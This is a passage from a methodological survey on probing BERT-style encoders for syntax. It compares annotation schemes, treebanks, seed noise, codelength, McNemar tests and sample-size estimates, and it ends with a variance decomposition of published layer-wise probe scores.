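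The authors describe this as a preference of the encoders for UD, but their own checks suggest that it may depend on the height of the trees and the type of probe. When they fine-tuned BERT to train full parsers on the two schemes, the difference nearly disappeared (89.9 UAS for UD and 89.6 for SUD), so SUD trees are not harder to learn in general. With the structural probe, UD's advantage tended to be larger in languages where average tree height increased more from UD to SUD (a correlation of 0.82). Average height rises from 4.4 to 8.2 in Japanese, which has many function words, but only from 3.0 to 3.4 in Turkish. The structural probe has to fit all the distances in a tree with a single matrix, which may be harder for tall trees. A different kind of probe on the same vectors might show a smaller preference, or none.

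The schemes scored the same on sentences of up to ten words, but UD scored higher on longer ones. A researcher working with a treebank of short messages could have concluded that the annotation scheme makes no difference.

Two papers could report UAS scores 4 points apart for the same encoder, language and sentences just because one used UD and the other SUD. Layer curves may vary less between schemes. Kulmizev and colleagues name layers 7 and 8 as the best for mBERT without distinguishing between the schemes, which suggests that the peak moved little if at all.

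### When the scheme moves the layer curve

Layer curves aren't always that stable. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, changed the scheme for semantic roles, the labels that record who did what to whom. In "John gave Mary a book", John is the agent, Mary the recipient and the book the theme. They compared three schemes on the same sentences:

| Scheme | Type of label | Labels, English | Labels, German |
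|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | Numbered roles, such as Arg0 and Arg1 | 5 | 10 |
| VerbNet | General roles shared by many verbs, such as Agent | 23 | 29 |
| FrameNet | Roles specific to a situation, such as Buyer and Seller | 189 | 300 |

A linear probe received mBERT's vectors for the verb and for one of its arguments, and learned separate mixing weights for the two. To interpret these weights, Kuznetsov and Gurevych trained probes on simpler tasks, which they call anchor tasks, including part-of-speech tagging and dependency relations. They then measured how far each role curve lay from each anchor curve with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

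$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{\ell} p^{(\ell)} \log \frac{p^{(\ell)}}{q^{(\ell)}}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are two sets of mixing weights. Like the distance suggested for the Dutch curves, it is 0 for identical curves and grows as they diverge.

The choice of scheme made little difference for the arguments, where the weights fell mostly on the same layers as the dependency probe's. It mattered a good deal for the verbs. The probe again used the dependency layers with English PropBank labels, but with VerbNet and FrameNet labels it used the layers where the anchor probes found word identity. This makes sense, because VerbNet and FrameNet both assign roles according to groups of verbs with related meanings. So Tenney and colleagues' claim that semantic roles follow syntax in the order of BERT's layers depends partly on their use of PropBank.

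All three schemes used the same encoder and the same sentences, so vector length alone can't explain why the curves diverged.

The number of labels could explain the difference, but the German results make that less likely. German PropBank has only 10 labels, yet its verb curve resembled those of VerbNet and FrameNet. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute this to how the German labels were made. They began as FrameNet labels, which other researchers converted semi-automatically into PropBank style, and the numbered roles stayed consistent only within each FrameNet situation. If Kuznetsov and Gurevych are right, the probe's results reflect the corpus's FrameNet origin, even though its labels look like PropBank. This explanation is plausible but untested. The German corpus is also much smaller, with 5,500 role examples against 23,900, and the German PropBank probe reached only 71% accuracy against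 96% in English.

This study shows that probes can produce different curves even when the task name, text and encoder are the same. It doesn't show that the part-of-speech and dependency curves would change under another annotation scheme, because those probes served only as reference points, each with a single annotation per language.

### Dependency trees against phrase-structure trees

A more drastic change of scheme is to replace dependency trees with constituency trees, which divide a sentence into nested phrases. Earlier comparisons of the two generally used different sentences for each. To remove that difference, Alzetta, Miaschi and colleagues (2025) collected 87,376 sentences with both kinds of annotation, in 10 languages, for *Parallel Trees*.

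Their linear probes used mBERT's vector for a whole sentence to predict four numbers that describe the sentence's tree, such as its depth and the average length of its clauses. They didn't predict heads or labels. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and true values. Probes scored higher on constituency trees in six languages, including Dutch, French and Italian, and on dependency trees in four, including Catalan and Spanish, but the differences were mostly small.

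Two details make it hard to conclude from this that the encoder itself represents constituency trees better. An encoder with random weights also scored higher on constituency trees in every language, so at least part of that advantage may not come from learned grammar. The result also changed with sentence length. On the longest tenth of the sentences, scores were higher for dependency trees in seven of the ten languages. In Dutch, the probe predicted clause length better for constituency trees on the whole treebank (by 0.21), but better for dependency trees on the shortest sentences (by 0.53).

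The two tasks differ even when they use the same sentences. "Depth" counts arcs between words in a dependency tree and nested phrases in a constituency tree. The Catalan trees have an average depth of 5 as dependency trees and 15 as constituency trees, because the constituency annotators gave phrases a lot of internal structure. The lower scores for Catalan and Spanish depth may be due more to that decision than to mBERT.

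Alzetta and colleagues contrast their mixed results with the more consistent advantage for UD that Kulmizev and colleagues found. The two studies don't really conflict, since Kulmizev and colleagues trained probes to rebuild trees from word vectors, while Alzetta and colleagues trained theirs to estimate summary numbers from a sentence vector. In both studies, the effect of the scheme varied with the language and with sentence length. A scheme comparison on one treebank is therefore weak evidence about others.

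### How consistent treebanks with one scheme are

Two treebanks that both follow UD can still differ in how they annotate the same construction. Zeldes and Schneider (2023), in *Are UD Treebanks Getting More Consistent?*, measured this for the two largest English UD treebanks, GUM and the English Web Treebank (EWT). EWT began as phrase-structure trees, which its developers converted first to an older dependency scheme and then to UD.

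Zeldes and Schneider trained a full parser on each treebank and tested it on both. They repeated this for six UD releases, using the same GUM documents each time. The scores below are labelled attachment scores (LAS), the percentage of words with both the correct head and the correct relation, averaged over three runs.

| Training treebank | Test on EWT, release 2.6 | Test on EWT, release 2.11 | Test on GUM, release 2.6 | Test on GUM, release 2.11 |
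|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWT | 90.2 | 90.9 | 83.9 | 84.7 |
| GUM | 81.8 | 84.3 | 87.9 | 89.5 |

In release 2.11, a parser scores 6.6 points lower on EWT when it is trained on GUM instead of EWT, and 4.7 points lower on GUM when it is trained on EWT instead of GUM. Some of that loss comes from genre and some from annotation, and the table doesn't show how much comes from each. Comparing releases is more informative, because the maintainers revised the annotation and the division into words but kept the same texts. Those revisions alone raised the GUM-trained parser's score on EWT by 2.5 points.

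Zeldes and Schneider conclude that the treebanks are becoming more similar. This is clear on EWT, where the gap between the two parsers shrank from 8.5 points to 6.6. On GUM, the gap grew slightly, from 4.0 to 4.7, because the parser trained on GUM improved more than the one trained on EWT.

The remaining mismatches are concrete:

- In "Page 3", the number has the label nummod (numeric modifier) in EWT and dep (unspecified dependency) in GUM.
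- The head of "Hong Kong" is "Kong" in EWT and "Hong" in GUM.
- The head of "Marvel Consultants, Inc." is "Inc." in EWT, while GUM's conventions would make it "Consultants".

The same prediction about such a phrase can be right in one treebank and wrong in the other. But names and numbers are a small part of most texts, and the most common confusion on both test sets was over whether a prepositional phrase modifies a noun or a verb, which is an ordinary parsing problem.

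Part-of-speech tags seem to be more consistent. Zeldes and Schneider cite a 2020 study by Aggarwal and Zeman, which found tagging relatively consistent within most languages in UD. But the tags change between releases. In release 2.8, the maintainers of both treebanks stopped tagging every word in a proper name as a proper noun, so "Glowing" in "the Glowing Sea" became a verb. The correct tag for such a word therefore depends on which release of the treebank a probe is trained on.

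These are parser scores, and a probe on frozen vectors might lose more or less than a parser does. They are still a reason to inspect a sample of shared constructions before treating two UD treebanks as equivalent. Gerdes and colleagues offer an easy check that needs no second treebank. They convert UD trees to SUD and back, and the trees that change very often contain non-standard uses of UD. This won't catch every difference in convention, but it helps identify constructions to inspect.

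### Text the encoder has already seen

As with the Dutch treebanks, an encoder's pretraining data may contain the exact sentences of a corpus, or only a lot of similar text. Unlike mBERT, the ELMo models in the study by Kulmizev and colleagues were also trained on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. In a comparison of encyclopedia text with web text, the two encoders could therefore have an advantage on different corpora.

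If the pretraining data are public, a researcher can search them for the treebank's sentences and score the probe separately on test sentences that appear in the data and test sentences that don't. Matching the two groups for genre and length leaves their presence in the pretraining data as the main difference. If the probe scores about the same on both groups, the overlap doesn't explain the result.

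When an encoder's training data are secret, the best substitute is text written after those data were collected. GUM is useful here because it grows every year, though a document must have been written after that date, not just added to GUM after it. If a recent encoder was trained on a broad sample of the web, its training data may also include the UD annotation files, labels included, because the treebanks are free to download. Even a perfect score on two corpora could then partly reflect memorized labels.

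### Matching the pair to the claim

The rule is to vary whatever the claim generalises over and hold the rest as constant as possible.

For a claim about kinds of text, such as "BERT's middle layers are best for tagging in speech as well as writing", the annotation should stay fixed. Two parts of one treebank are the best choice, followed by two treebanks from the same release that share annotators or a conversion script. Two unrelated UD treebanks are acceptable if the researcher checks a sample for annotation mismatches. The genres should also differ enough that the claim could fail.

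A claim about grammar itself, such as "BERT encodes which word is the head", needs to be tested on the same text annotated under two schemes. If the result holds only for UD heads, the claim should mention UD. For dependencies, converting UD treebanks to SUD makes this test easy. For tagging, some treebanks carry several tag sets for the same words. *All Roads Lead to UD* describes three in GUM, including the Penn Treebank tags.

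A claim that a finding doesn't depend on the dataset at all needs both changes, made one at a time. Any two UD treebanks and their SUD conversions give four corpora:

| | UD | SUD |
|---|---|---|
| EWT | EWT in UD | EWT in SUD |
| GUM | GUM in UD | GUM in SUD |

Results in the same row differ only in annotation scheme, while those in the same column differ in text and in any conventions that still vary between the treebanks. If the gap between EWT and GUM is much larger under one scheme than the other, the effect of the text depends on the scheme, and comparing a single pair of corpora would have given a misleading answer.

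## Measuring the noise before comparing corpora

If a tagging probe scores 97.0% on one corpus and 96.6% on another, the difference between the corpora may not be the cause. Retraining the probe, or testing it on other sentences from the same corpus, might change the score just as much. A difference between corpora needs an explanation only if it is larger than this noise. Noise also makes agreement weaker evidence, because it can hide a real difference. The noise has five main sources: the random seed, the size of the test set, the size of the training set, the type of classifier, and the training run that produced the encoder.

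### Random seeds

A probe starts training from random weights and usually sees its examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes both, so two seeds give slightly different probes. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained tagging probes on ELMo's three layers with the Penn Treebank, using five seeds. Layer 1 scored higher than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) but lower with another (97.38% against 97.48%), although the encoder, treebank and type of probe stayed the same. Anyone who ran one seed on each of two corpora could have mistaken such a change for an effect of the corpus.

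Layer 1 is probably better. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe designs, and layer 1 had the higher accuracy in every one, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. The seed that favoured layer 2 looks like an exception, but a researcher who had run only that seed couldn't have known it was one.

Seeds matter more on some tasks than others. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues ran linear probes on 208 English datasets and 59 language models, with five seeds each. The average standard deviation was 0.02, or about two points out of 100. Many of these tasks are harder than tagging, so tagging scores should vary less. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax in seven recent models, reports standard deviations of 0 to 6.4 points over three seeds. For one model, the three accuracies were 60.4%, 47.9% and 62.5%. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of only 48 items,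 each worth about two points.

### Codelength

Voita and Titov propose codelength, the measure that Fayyaz and colleagues used on single layers, as steadier than accuracy. In their online version, a sender transmits the treebank's labels in bits to a receiver who already has the encoder's vectors:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a type of probe, a seed and a training method, and divide the data into blocks. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the data, and each of the ten later blocks roughly doubles the amount sent so far.
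2. The sender transmits the first block's labels without a probe. With $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
3. Both train the same probe on the first block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the second. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a confident correct prediction is cheap (0.15 bits at 90%) and a confident mistake is expensive.
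4. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far and use it for the next block, until no labels remain.

Nobody actually transmits anything. The researcher trains the series of probes and adds up the costs:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is the position where block $i$ ends, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. The vectors are $x$ and the labels are $y$. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code because it soon needs fewer bits to encode the labels.

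Dividing the cost of sending all $N$ labels without a probe by the codelength gives the compression ratio:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{N \log_2 K}{L}$$

The Penn Treebank data has 950,028 training words and 45 tags, so sending the tags without a probe takes about 5.2 million bits. With layer 1 of ELMo it takes about 98,000 bits, a compression ratio of 53, compared with 44 for layer 2. Layer 1 came first with all five seeds. Across the ten probe designs, its codelength ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits, and layer 2's from 107 to 116. Codelength may be steadier than accuracy because it adds up the probe's confidence over nearly a million labels, while accuracy depends on about 1,400 errors on the test set.

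Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment on a second dataset, with 2.07 million training words and 48 tags, using a different version of ELMo and a different probe:

| Compression (online code) | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 29.5 | 53.1 | 44.3 |
| Second dataset | 24.5 | 58.8 | 52.3 |

The order of the layers is the same on both datasets. But the last two columns would not show that these layers represent the second dataset's tags more clearly, even if the encoder and probe had been identical.

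The ratio corrects for the fact that more labels, and more kinds of label, take more bits to send, but it doesn't remove the effect of $N$ altogether. In the invented example below, one probe learns at the same rate on two corpora with 16 tags each. The number of bits needed per word falls from 4 without a probe to 2 after training on 100 words, 1 after 200, 0.5 after 400, 0.4 after 1,000, 0.3 after 2,000 and 0.25 after 4,000.

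| Part of the corpus | Bits, corpus of 1,000 words | Bits, corpus of 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| First 10% | 100 × 4 = 400 | 1,000 × 4 = 4,000 |
| Next 10% | 100 × 2 = 200 | 1,000 × 0.4 = 400 |
| Next 20% | 200 × 1 = 200 | 2,000 × 0.3 = 600 |
| Last 60% | 600 × 0.5 = 300 | 6,000 × 0.25 = 1,500 |
| Codelength | 1,100 | 6,500 |
| Without a probe | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Compression | 3.6 | 6.2 |

The larger corpus gets a much better ratio only because most of its labels come after the probe has learned the task. Cutting both corpora to the same size fixes this.

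The number of labels causes a different problem, because $\log_2 K$ treats all the labels as equally common. Adding a seventeenth tag that occurs once in the corpus would raise the ratio by 2% without making the task any harder. And if half the words in one corpus are nouns, its tags are easier to guess without looking at the vectors. Voita and Titov mention another baseline, a code based only on the frequency of each label. With this baseline the numerator becomes $N \cdot H$, where $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$ and $p_k$ is the share of words with label $k$. This baseline is better for comparing corpora, but it can't correct for one corpus having tags that are harder to tell apart in context.

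Codelength is also noisy. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, found that the online version depends on the order of the data. The early blocks sometimes take more bits than sending the labels without a probe, especially if their labels are unbalanced. This is a serious risk with small treebanks. The first 0.1% of the data is 950 words in the Penn Treebank but 75 words, or about six sentences, in the Dutch Wikipedia treebank. Researchers should shuffle the sentences and average over several orders.

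### How small a difference the test set can show

If a probe's errors on $n$ test words are independent, the standard error of its accuracy $p$ is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error for 97% accuracy on the 11,581 test words of the Dutch Wikipedia treebank is $\sqrt{0.97 \times 0.03 / 11581}$, or 0.16 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 96.7% to 97.3%. The difference between two such scores from separate test sets of this size has a standard error of 0.22 points, so only differences of more than about 0.44 points can be distinguished from noise. The intervals are much wider for small treebanks. Zhu and colleagues list a Marathi treebank with 448 test words, on which a score of 90% would have a 95% interval of nearly three points either way.

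Neighbouring layers often differ by less than 0.44 points. But a researcher tests them on the same words, and a paired test takes advantage of this. Suppose that layer A scores 97.0% on the Dutch test words and layer B scores 97.3%, with these invented counts:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 11,172 | 62 |
| A wrong | 97 | 250 |

McNemar's test, which Zhu and colleagues use, ignores the words that both layers tag correctly or both get wrong. It asks whether the remaining 159 words split more unevenly than chance would explain:

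$$\chi^2 = \frac{(97 - 62)^2}{97 + 62} = 7.7$$

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the test detects a gap of 0.3 points that a comparison of two separate scores would miss. The paired gap has a standard error of only 0.11 points, because words that are hard for both layers no longer add noise. (Zhu and colleagues print the formula with proportions instead of counts. Anyone using it that way has to multiply the result by the number of test items.)

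The example also shows why comparing separate confidence intervals is a poor test. The intervals for A and B overlap even though the difference is significant. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), which compares encoders on a Latin text, also cautions that overlapping intervals in its own results don't show that there is no difference.

Words from two corpora can't be paired. Zhu and colleagues leave comparisons between tasks as an open problem for this reason, and the same problem arises with two treebanks that contain different sentences. A researcher can still calculate the paired gap between two layers on each corpus and compare the gaps. With test sets like the one above, a change in the gap of more than about 0.3 points would be distinguishable from noise. This is another reason to prefer claims about the shape of layer curves to claims about absolute scores.

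All these figures are somewhat optimistic because they treat errors within a sentence as independent. A garbled sentence or an unusual construction can cause several mistakes. If sentences average $m$ words and the errors within them have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$. With a modest correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.26 for the Dutch Wikipedia test sentences, which average 13 words, and 1.37 for the news sentences, which average 18.5.

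### How many examples a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.8. Zhu and colleagues estimated it by simulation for probes that classify whole sentences. They repeatedly drew samples from the test data, ran McNemar's test on each, and calculated the share of significant results, pooling over runs with different seeds.

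One comparison used a linear probe to predict whether a sentence is in the past or present tense, with input from either multilingual BERT or GloVe, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT was ahead by about three points on the largest test set. A test set of 1,024 sentences had too little statistical power to detect this difference, but one of 4,096 had enough. Detecting the damage to a deliberately corrupted BERT model took only 256 sentences, because the gap was about 13 points. On a word-order task, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer differed by about one point, and 16,384 sentences weren't enough to separate them.

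The required number grows quickly as the gap shrinks. For a paired test at the 5% level with a power of 0.8, a standard approximation is

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\, d}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in accuracy and $d$ is the share of items that only one of the two probes gets right. In the Dutch example $d$ is 1.4% and $\Delta$ is 0.3 points, so the test needs about 12,000 words, slightly more than the treebank has. If the gap were 0.1 points and $d$ stayed the same, it would need about 108,000. Few treebanks have that many test words, so most reports of a best layer that wins by a tenth of a point are too uncertain to compare across corpora.

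Zhu and colleagues also offer a formula for the number of training examples, but it relies on a wrong count of the different classifiers the probe could become. For a probe with 4,097 weights of 32 bits each, they count $2^{32} \times 4097$ possibilities instead of $(2^{32})^{4097}$. In their example, the formula gives 40,000 examples. With the right count it would give about 73 million, which is useless as practical advice. The simulations don't depend on this formula, so they are the part of the paper to use.

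### Training-set size and type of classifier

The size of the training set and the choice of classifier can change which encoder ranks first. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, tested this with sentence embeddings, which represent each sentence as a single vector. They ranked seven encoders on nine English tasks, such as predicting whether the subject is singular or plural, or the depth of the syntax tree. They did this for all 24 combinations of four classifiers and six training sizes, from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences, and always tested on 10,000 sentences.

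For each classifier, they correlated the encoders' scores at one training size with their scores at another. The table gives the average over all pairs of sizes and the lowest value for any pair:

| Classifier | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Network with a hidden layer | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.62 |
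| Naive Bayes | 0.67 | 0.29 |

Changing the classifier had a larger effect. Logistic regression and the network agreed fairly well (average correlation 0.79), but logistic regression and naive Bayes hardly agreed (0.20).

Eger and colleagues then looked for a "region of stability", meaning the combinations whose rankings were closest to the ranking with the most support overall. Logistic regression with 10,000 training sentences scored highest, at 7.6 out of 9, and with 20,000 sentences it scored 7.3. The smallest and largest sizes, 2,000 and 100,000, were the least stable, although 100,000 was the standard in the toolkit they used. This is partly to be expected, since a size in the middle of the range has more sizes close to it, and similar sizes tend to give similar rankings.

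They warn against mistaking the region of stability for a "region of truth", because many settings can share the same bias. The correlations rest on only seven encoders. The study covers whole sentences, so its figure of 10,000 isn't a target for tagging, where one sentence supplies a dozen or more training examples.

If two corpora have training sets of different sizes, encoders can rank differently on them even when the text itself makes no difference. The Dutch news treebank has about two and a half times as many training words as the Wikipedia one. A larger training set gives a big probe more opportunity to memorise words, so the effect of training set size may depend on the probe.

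### The encoder's training run

Most probing studies use one published copy of each encoder. Training the same design again with another random seed would produce a different encoder. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 BERT-base models trained with different random seeds so that researchers can check whether a finding holds for BERT's training procedure or only for one copy.

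The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?* (Aribandi, Tay and Metzler, 2021) examined three diagnostic tests for language models and found substantial variation between BERT models that differed only in details such as the seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found much more stability in linguistic probes. It used probes that mix the layers and minimise codelength to study ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of models that predict the next word piece. Results for tagging and dependency relations were similar across runs, but two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, were outliers with sudden spikes in their training loss. Runs of the same model can also have similar average scores but behave differently. On multiple-choice questions, their accuracy was similar but they agreed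 only moderately on individual answers.

Comparing two corpora with the same encoder cancels out some of this variation, unless a particular run happens to represent one kind of text unusually well. With a single copy of the encoder, as with BERTje, the conclusion applies only to that copy.

### A procedure for comparing two corpora

1. **Choose a margin.** Before looking at any results, decide how large a difference would matter, such as half a point. Use the same encoder, type of probe and label set on both corpora.
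2. **Match the sizes.** Draw whole sentences at random from the larger training set until it has as many words as the smaller one, and repeat this several times. The Dutch news treebank is large enough for two separate samples the size of the Wikipedia treebank. The difference between the two news samples shows how much variation to expect when the corpus hasn't changed.
3. **Repeat the seeds.** Train each probe with at least five seeds and average the scores.
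4. **Resample sentences.** Draw test sentences with replacement, 1,000 times or more, separately for each corpus. Within a corpus, use the same draw for every layer, which keeps the layers paired. Resample the seeds as well. Sellam and colleagues do this with the encoder's training runs, in a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap. If several runs are available, use the same draw of runs for both corpora.
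5. **Calculate the difference between the curves.** For each draw and each layer $\ell$, compute $(A_\ell - \bar{A}) - (B_\ell - \bar{B})$, where $A_\ell$ and $B_\ell$ are the scores on the two corpora and the bars mark averages over the layers. This compares the shapes of the curves. For absolute scores, use $A_\ell - B_\ell$. The middle 95% of the values gives an interval for each layer, though with thirteen layers one interval may well exclude zero by chance.
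6. **Compare the intervals with the margin.** An interval from −0.2 to 0.3 points supports agreement to within half a point. One from −1.5 to 1.9 also includes zero, but it only means that the data can't settle the question.

Step 4 has to be done differently for mixing weights, because resampling the test set wouldn't change them. The researcher has to retrain the probes on new training samples with new seeds, then compare the distance $D$ between the two corpora's weights with the distance between weights from two samples of the same corpus. For the Dutch curves, this would show whether curves described as "mostly the same" are as close as curves from two samples of news.

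## Separating task from data: newswire against web text in English

A difference between two corpora can exceed the noise and still be much smaller than the difference between two tasks. The Dutch study's conclusion depends on a comparison of these two differences that was made only by eye. For English, Liu and colleagues published every probe's score at every layer, so the two differences can be compared numerically.

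### Three tasks on two treebanks

Liu and colleagues ran three of their seventeen tasks (part-of-speech tagging, arc prediction and arc labelling) on both the Penn Treebank, whose newswire comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the English Web Treebank. They trained a separate linear probe on each layer of each encoder.

For the two dependency tasks, they converted the Penn Treebank to UD, the scheme the web treebank uses. Changing the corpus therefore changes the text, the amount of training data and how the labels were produced, but the relations are nominally the same.

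The tagging comparison is less clear because the appendix on task set-up doesn't specify which tags the probes predicted. The Penn Treebank has its own set of 45 tags. The web treebank's files give each word two tags in separate columns, one universal and one specific to English, as the university tutorial *Probing BERT models with part-of-speech tagging* explains. The instructions for *contextual-repr-analysis*, the toolkit that Liu and colleagues released, list the UD file for web tagging, but that file contains both columns. If the probes predicted 17 universal tags on web text and 45 Penn tags on newswire, the label set changed along with the text.

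A researcher repeating the experiment should check which column the code reads and set the layer explicitly. The toolkit uses the topmost layer by default, which for BERT-base scores 0.9 points lower than the best layer in newswire tagging.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have long had a similar problem with personality tests. Two questionnaires about honesty may agree because both measure honesty, or because people answer all questionnaires in much the same way. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods. Measures of the same trait should agree across methods (convergent validity), and they should agree more than measures of different traits do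 (discriminant validity).

Their classic case of failure is a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Three of its subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but they correlated about as well or better with subtests of ordinary mental alertness, so there was little reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

For probes, the task takes the place of the trait and the corpus takes the place of the method. The four conditions that Campbell and Fiske set then become:

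1. Curves for the same task on two corpora correlate well above zero.
2. They correlate more closely than curves that share neither task nor corpus.
3. They also correlate more closely than curves for different tasks on the same corpus.
4. The tasks resemble one another in the same order, whichever corpora the curves come from.

Condition 1 is about convergence, and the other three are about discrimination. A paper that reports only that its curves "look the same on both corpora" has checked condition 1 but not the others.

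Campbell and Fiske add that independence between methods is a matter of degree. Agreement between two nearly identical methods shows only reliability. Two random samples of the same newspaper would be nearly identical in this sense, while newswire and web text differ more. But both curves come from the same encoder and the same type of probe, which could make any two curves look alike. In such cases Campbell and Fiske settle for "relative validity", meaning how much higher the same-trait correlations are than the others.

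Psychologists have since built elaborate statistical models on this framework. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these models often fail to converge or to separate trait from method clearly. Three tasks and two corpora probably can't support more than the simple comparison of correlations anyway.

### The correlations for BERT-base

These are the accuracies that Liu and colleagues report for BERT-base:

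| Layer | Tagging, newswire | Tagging, web | Arc prediction, newswire | Arc prediction, web | Arc labelling, newswire | Arc labelling, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.99 | 86.77 | 83.00 | 80.36 | 83.47 | 79.15 |
| 1 | 93.80 | 90.58 | 83.66 | 81.69 | 86.92 | 82.62 |
| 2 | 95.76 | 93.72 | 84.00 | 82.66 | 91.90 | 88.51 |
| 3 | 96.08 | 94.30 | 84.12 | 82.86 | 92.80 | 89.49 |
| 4 | 96.57 | 94.58 | 85.50 | 84.07 | 93.91 | 91.02 |
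| 5 | 96.68 | 94.93 | 86.67 | 84.69 | 94.87 | 92.01 |
| 6 | 96.95 | 95.15 | 87.98 | 85.91 | 95.57 | 93.01 |
| 7 | 96.92 | 95.12 | 88.24 | 86.30 | 95.65 | 93.31 |
| 8 | 96.80 | 95.21 | 88.64 | 86.49 | 95.90 | 93.39 |
| 9 | 96.68 | 94.94 | 88.76 | 86.17 | 95.84 | 93.32 |
| 10 | 96.54 | 94.51 | 88.16 | 85.86 | 95.42 | 92.82 |
| 11 | 96.40 | 94.31 | 87.74 | 85.40 | 95.09 | 92.37 |
| 12 | 96.09 | 93.86 | 85.93 | 83.99 | 94.79 | 91.70 |

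The correlations and percentages in the rest of this comparison are arithmetic on the published scores, and Liu and colleagues did not calculate them. To correlate two curves, subtract each curve's own average from its scores. If $u_\ell$ and $v_\ell$ are what remains at layer $\ell$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_\ell u_\ell v_\ell}{\sqrt{\sum_\ell u_\ell^2 \, \sum_\ell v_\ell^2}}$$

For arc prediction on the two corpora, this is $48.0 / \sqrt{52.4 \times 45.9} = 0.979$. The measure ignores how high a curve lies and how much it rises, and compares only the shape. Here are all fifteen pairs, with the same-task pairs in bold:

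| | Tagging, newswire | Prediction, newswire | Labelling, newswire | Tagging, web | Prediction, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, newswire | 0.712 | | | | |
| Labelling, newswire | 0.957 | 0.836 | | | |
| Tagging, web | **0.995** | 0.723 | 0.967 | | |
| Prediction, web | 0.831 | **0.979** | 0.918 | 0.842 | |
| Labelling, web | 0.949 | 0.852 | **0.999** | 0.961 | 0.930 |

BERT-base meets all four conditions. Each bold value is higher than every other value involving either of its two curves, whether or not the other curve comes from the same corpus. In all four combinations of corpora, tagging and labelling are the most alike, and tagging and prediction are the least alike.

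But correlations between different tasks, which ought to be low, are high too. The two dependency tasks correlate at 0.84 to 0.93, although one involves finding heads and the other naming relations. A correlation of 0.95 between corpora would therefore be unremarkable.

The curves for semantic tasks are even closer to the syntactic ones. Liu and colleagues also probed for semantic dependencies, which link words by their role in the sentence's meaning, using only one corpus for each task. BERT-base's curve for predicting semantic arcs correlates with its syntactic counterpart at 0.965 when the syntactic data is newswire and 0.897 when it is web text. For labelling, the correlations are 0.987 and 0.992. The two curves for syntactic arc prediction, one from each corpus, correlate at 0.979, so they are no more alike in shape than the curves for labelling syntactic and semantic relations.

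The semantic annotations also cover *Wall Street Journal* text, which might explain why the curve for semantic arc prediction resembles the newswire curve more than the web curve. But the labelling curves don't follow that pattern, so shared text can't be the whole explanation.

None of these correlations comes with a useful significance test. Each is computed from thirteen points, and neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so the points are far from independent.

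### How much of the variation belongs to the task

Correlations show that the task matters more than the corpus but not by how much. For that, the four dependency curves can be split into parts. Let $x_{tc\ell}$ be the score for task $t$ on corpus $c$ at layer $\ell$, minus the average of its own curve. Then

$$x_{tc\ell} = m_\ell + a_{t\ell} + b_{c\ell} + e_{tc\ell}$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the average of all four curves at layer $\ell$. The task part $a_{t\ell}$ is the average for the task over both corpora, minus $m_\ell$. The corpus part $b_{c\ell}$ is the average for the corpus over both tasks, minus $m_\ell$. The remainder $e_{tc\ell}$ is any effect of the corpus that differs between the tasks.

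At layer 0, $x$ for prediction is −3.34 on newswire and −3.98 on the web treebank. For labelling, it is −9.77 on newswire and −11.06 on the web treebank. The average of these four values, $m_0$, is −7.04. Prediction averages −3.66, so its task part is 3.38, and labelling's is −3.38. Newswire averages −6.55, so its corpus part is 0.48, and the web treebank's is −0.48. The remainder for each curve is 0.16 in absolute value.

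With two tasks and two corpora, the squares add up exactly:

$$\sum_{t,c,\ell} x_{tc\ell}^2 = 4\sum_\ell m_\ell^2 + 2\sum_{t,\ell} a_{t\ell}^2 + 2\sum_{c,\ell} b_{c\ell}^2 + \sum_{t,c,\ell} e_{tc\ell}^2$$

Dividing each term by the total gives its share. The first column of results uses the scores as published, and the other two show how much the answer depends on that choice.

| Share of the variation | All layers | All layers, curves rescaled to equal spread | Layers 2 to 12 only |
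|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all four curves | 84.3% | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Task | 15.0% | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| Corpus | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
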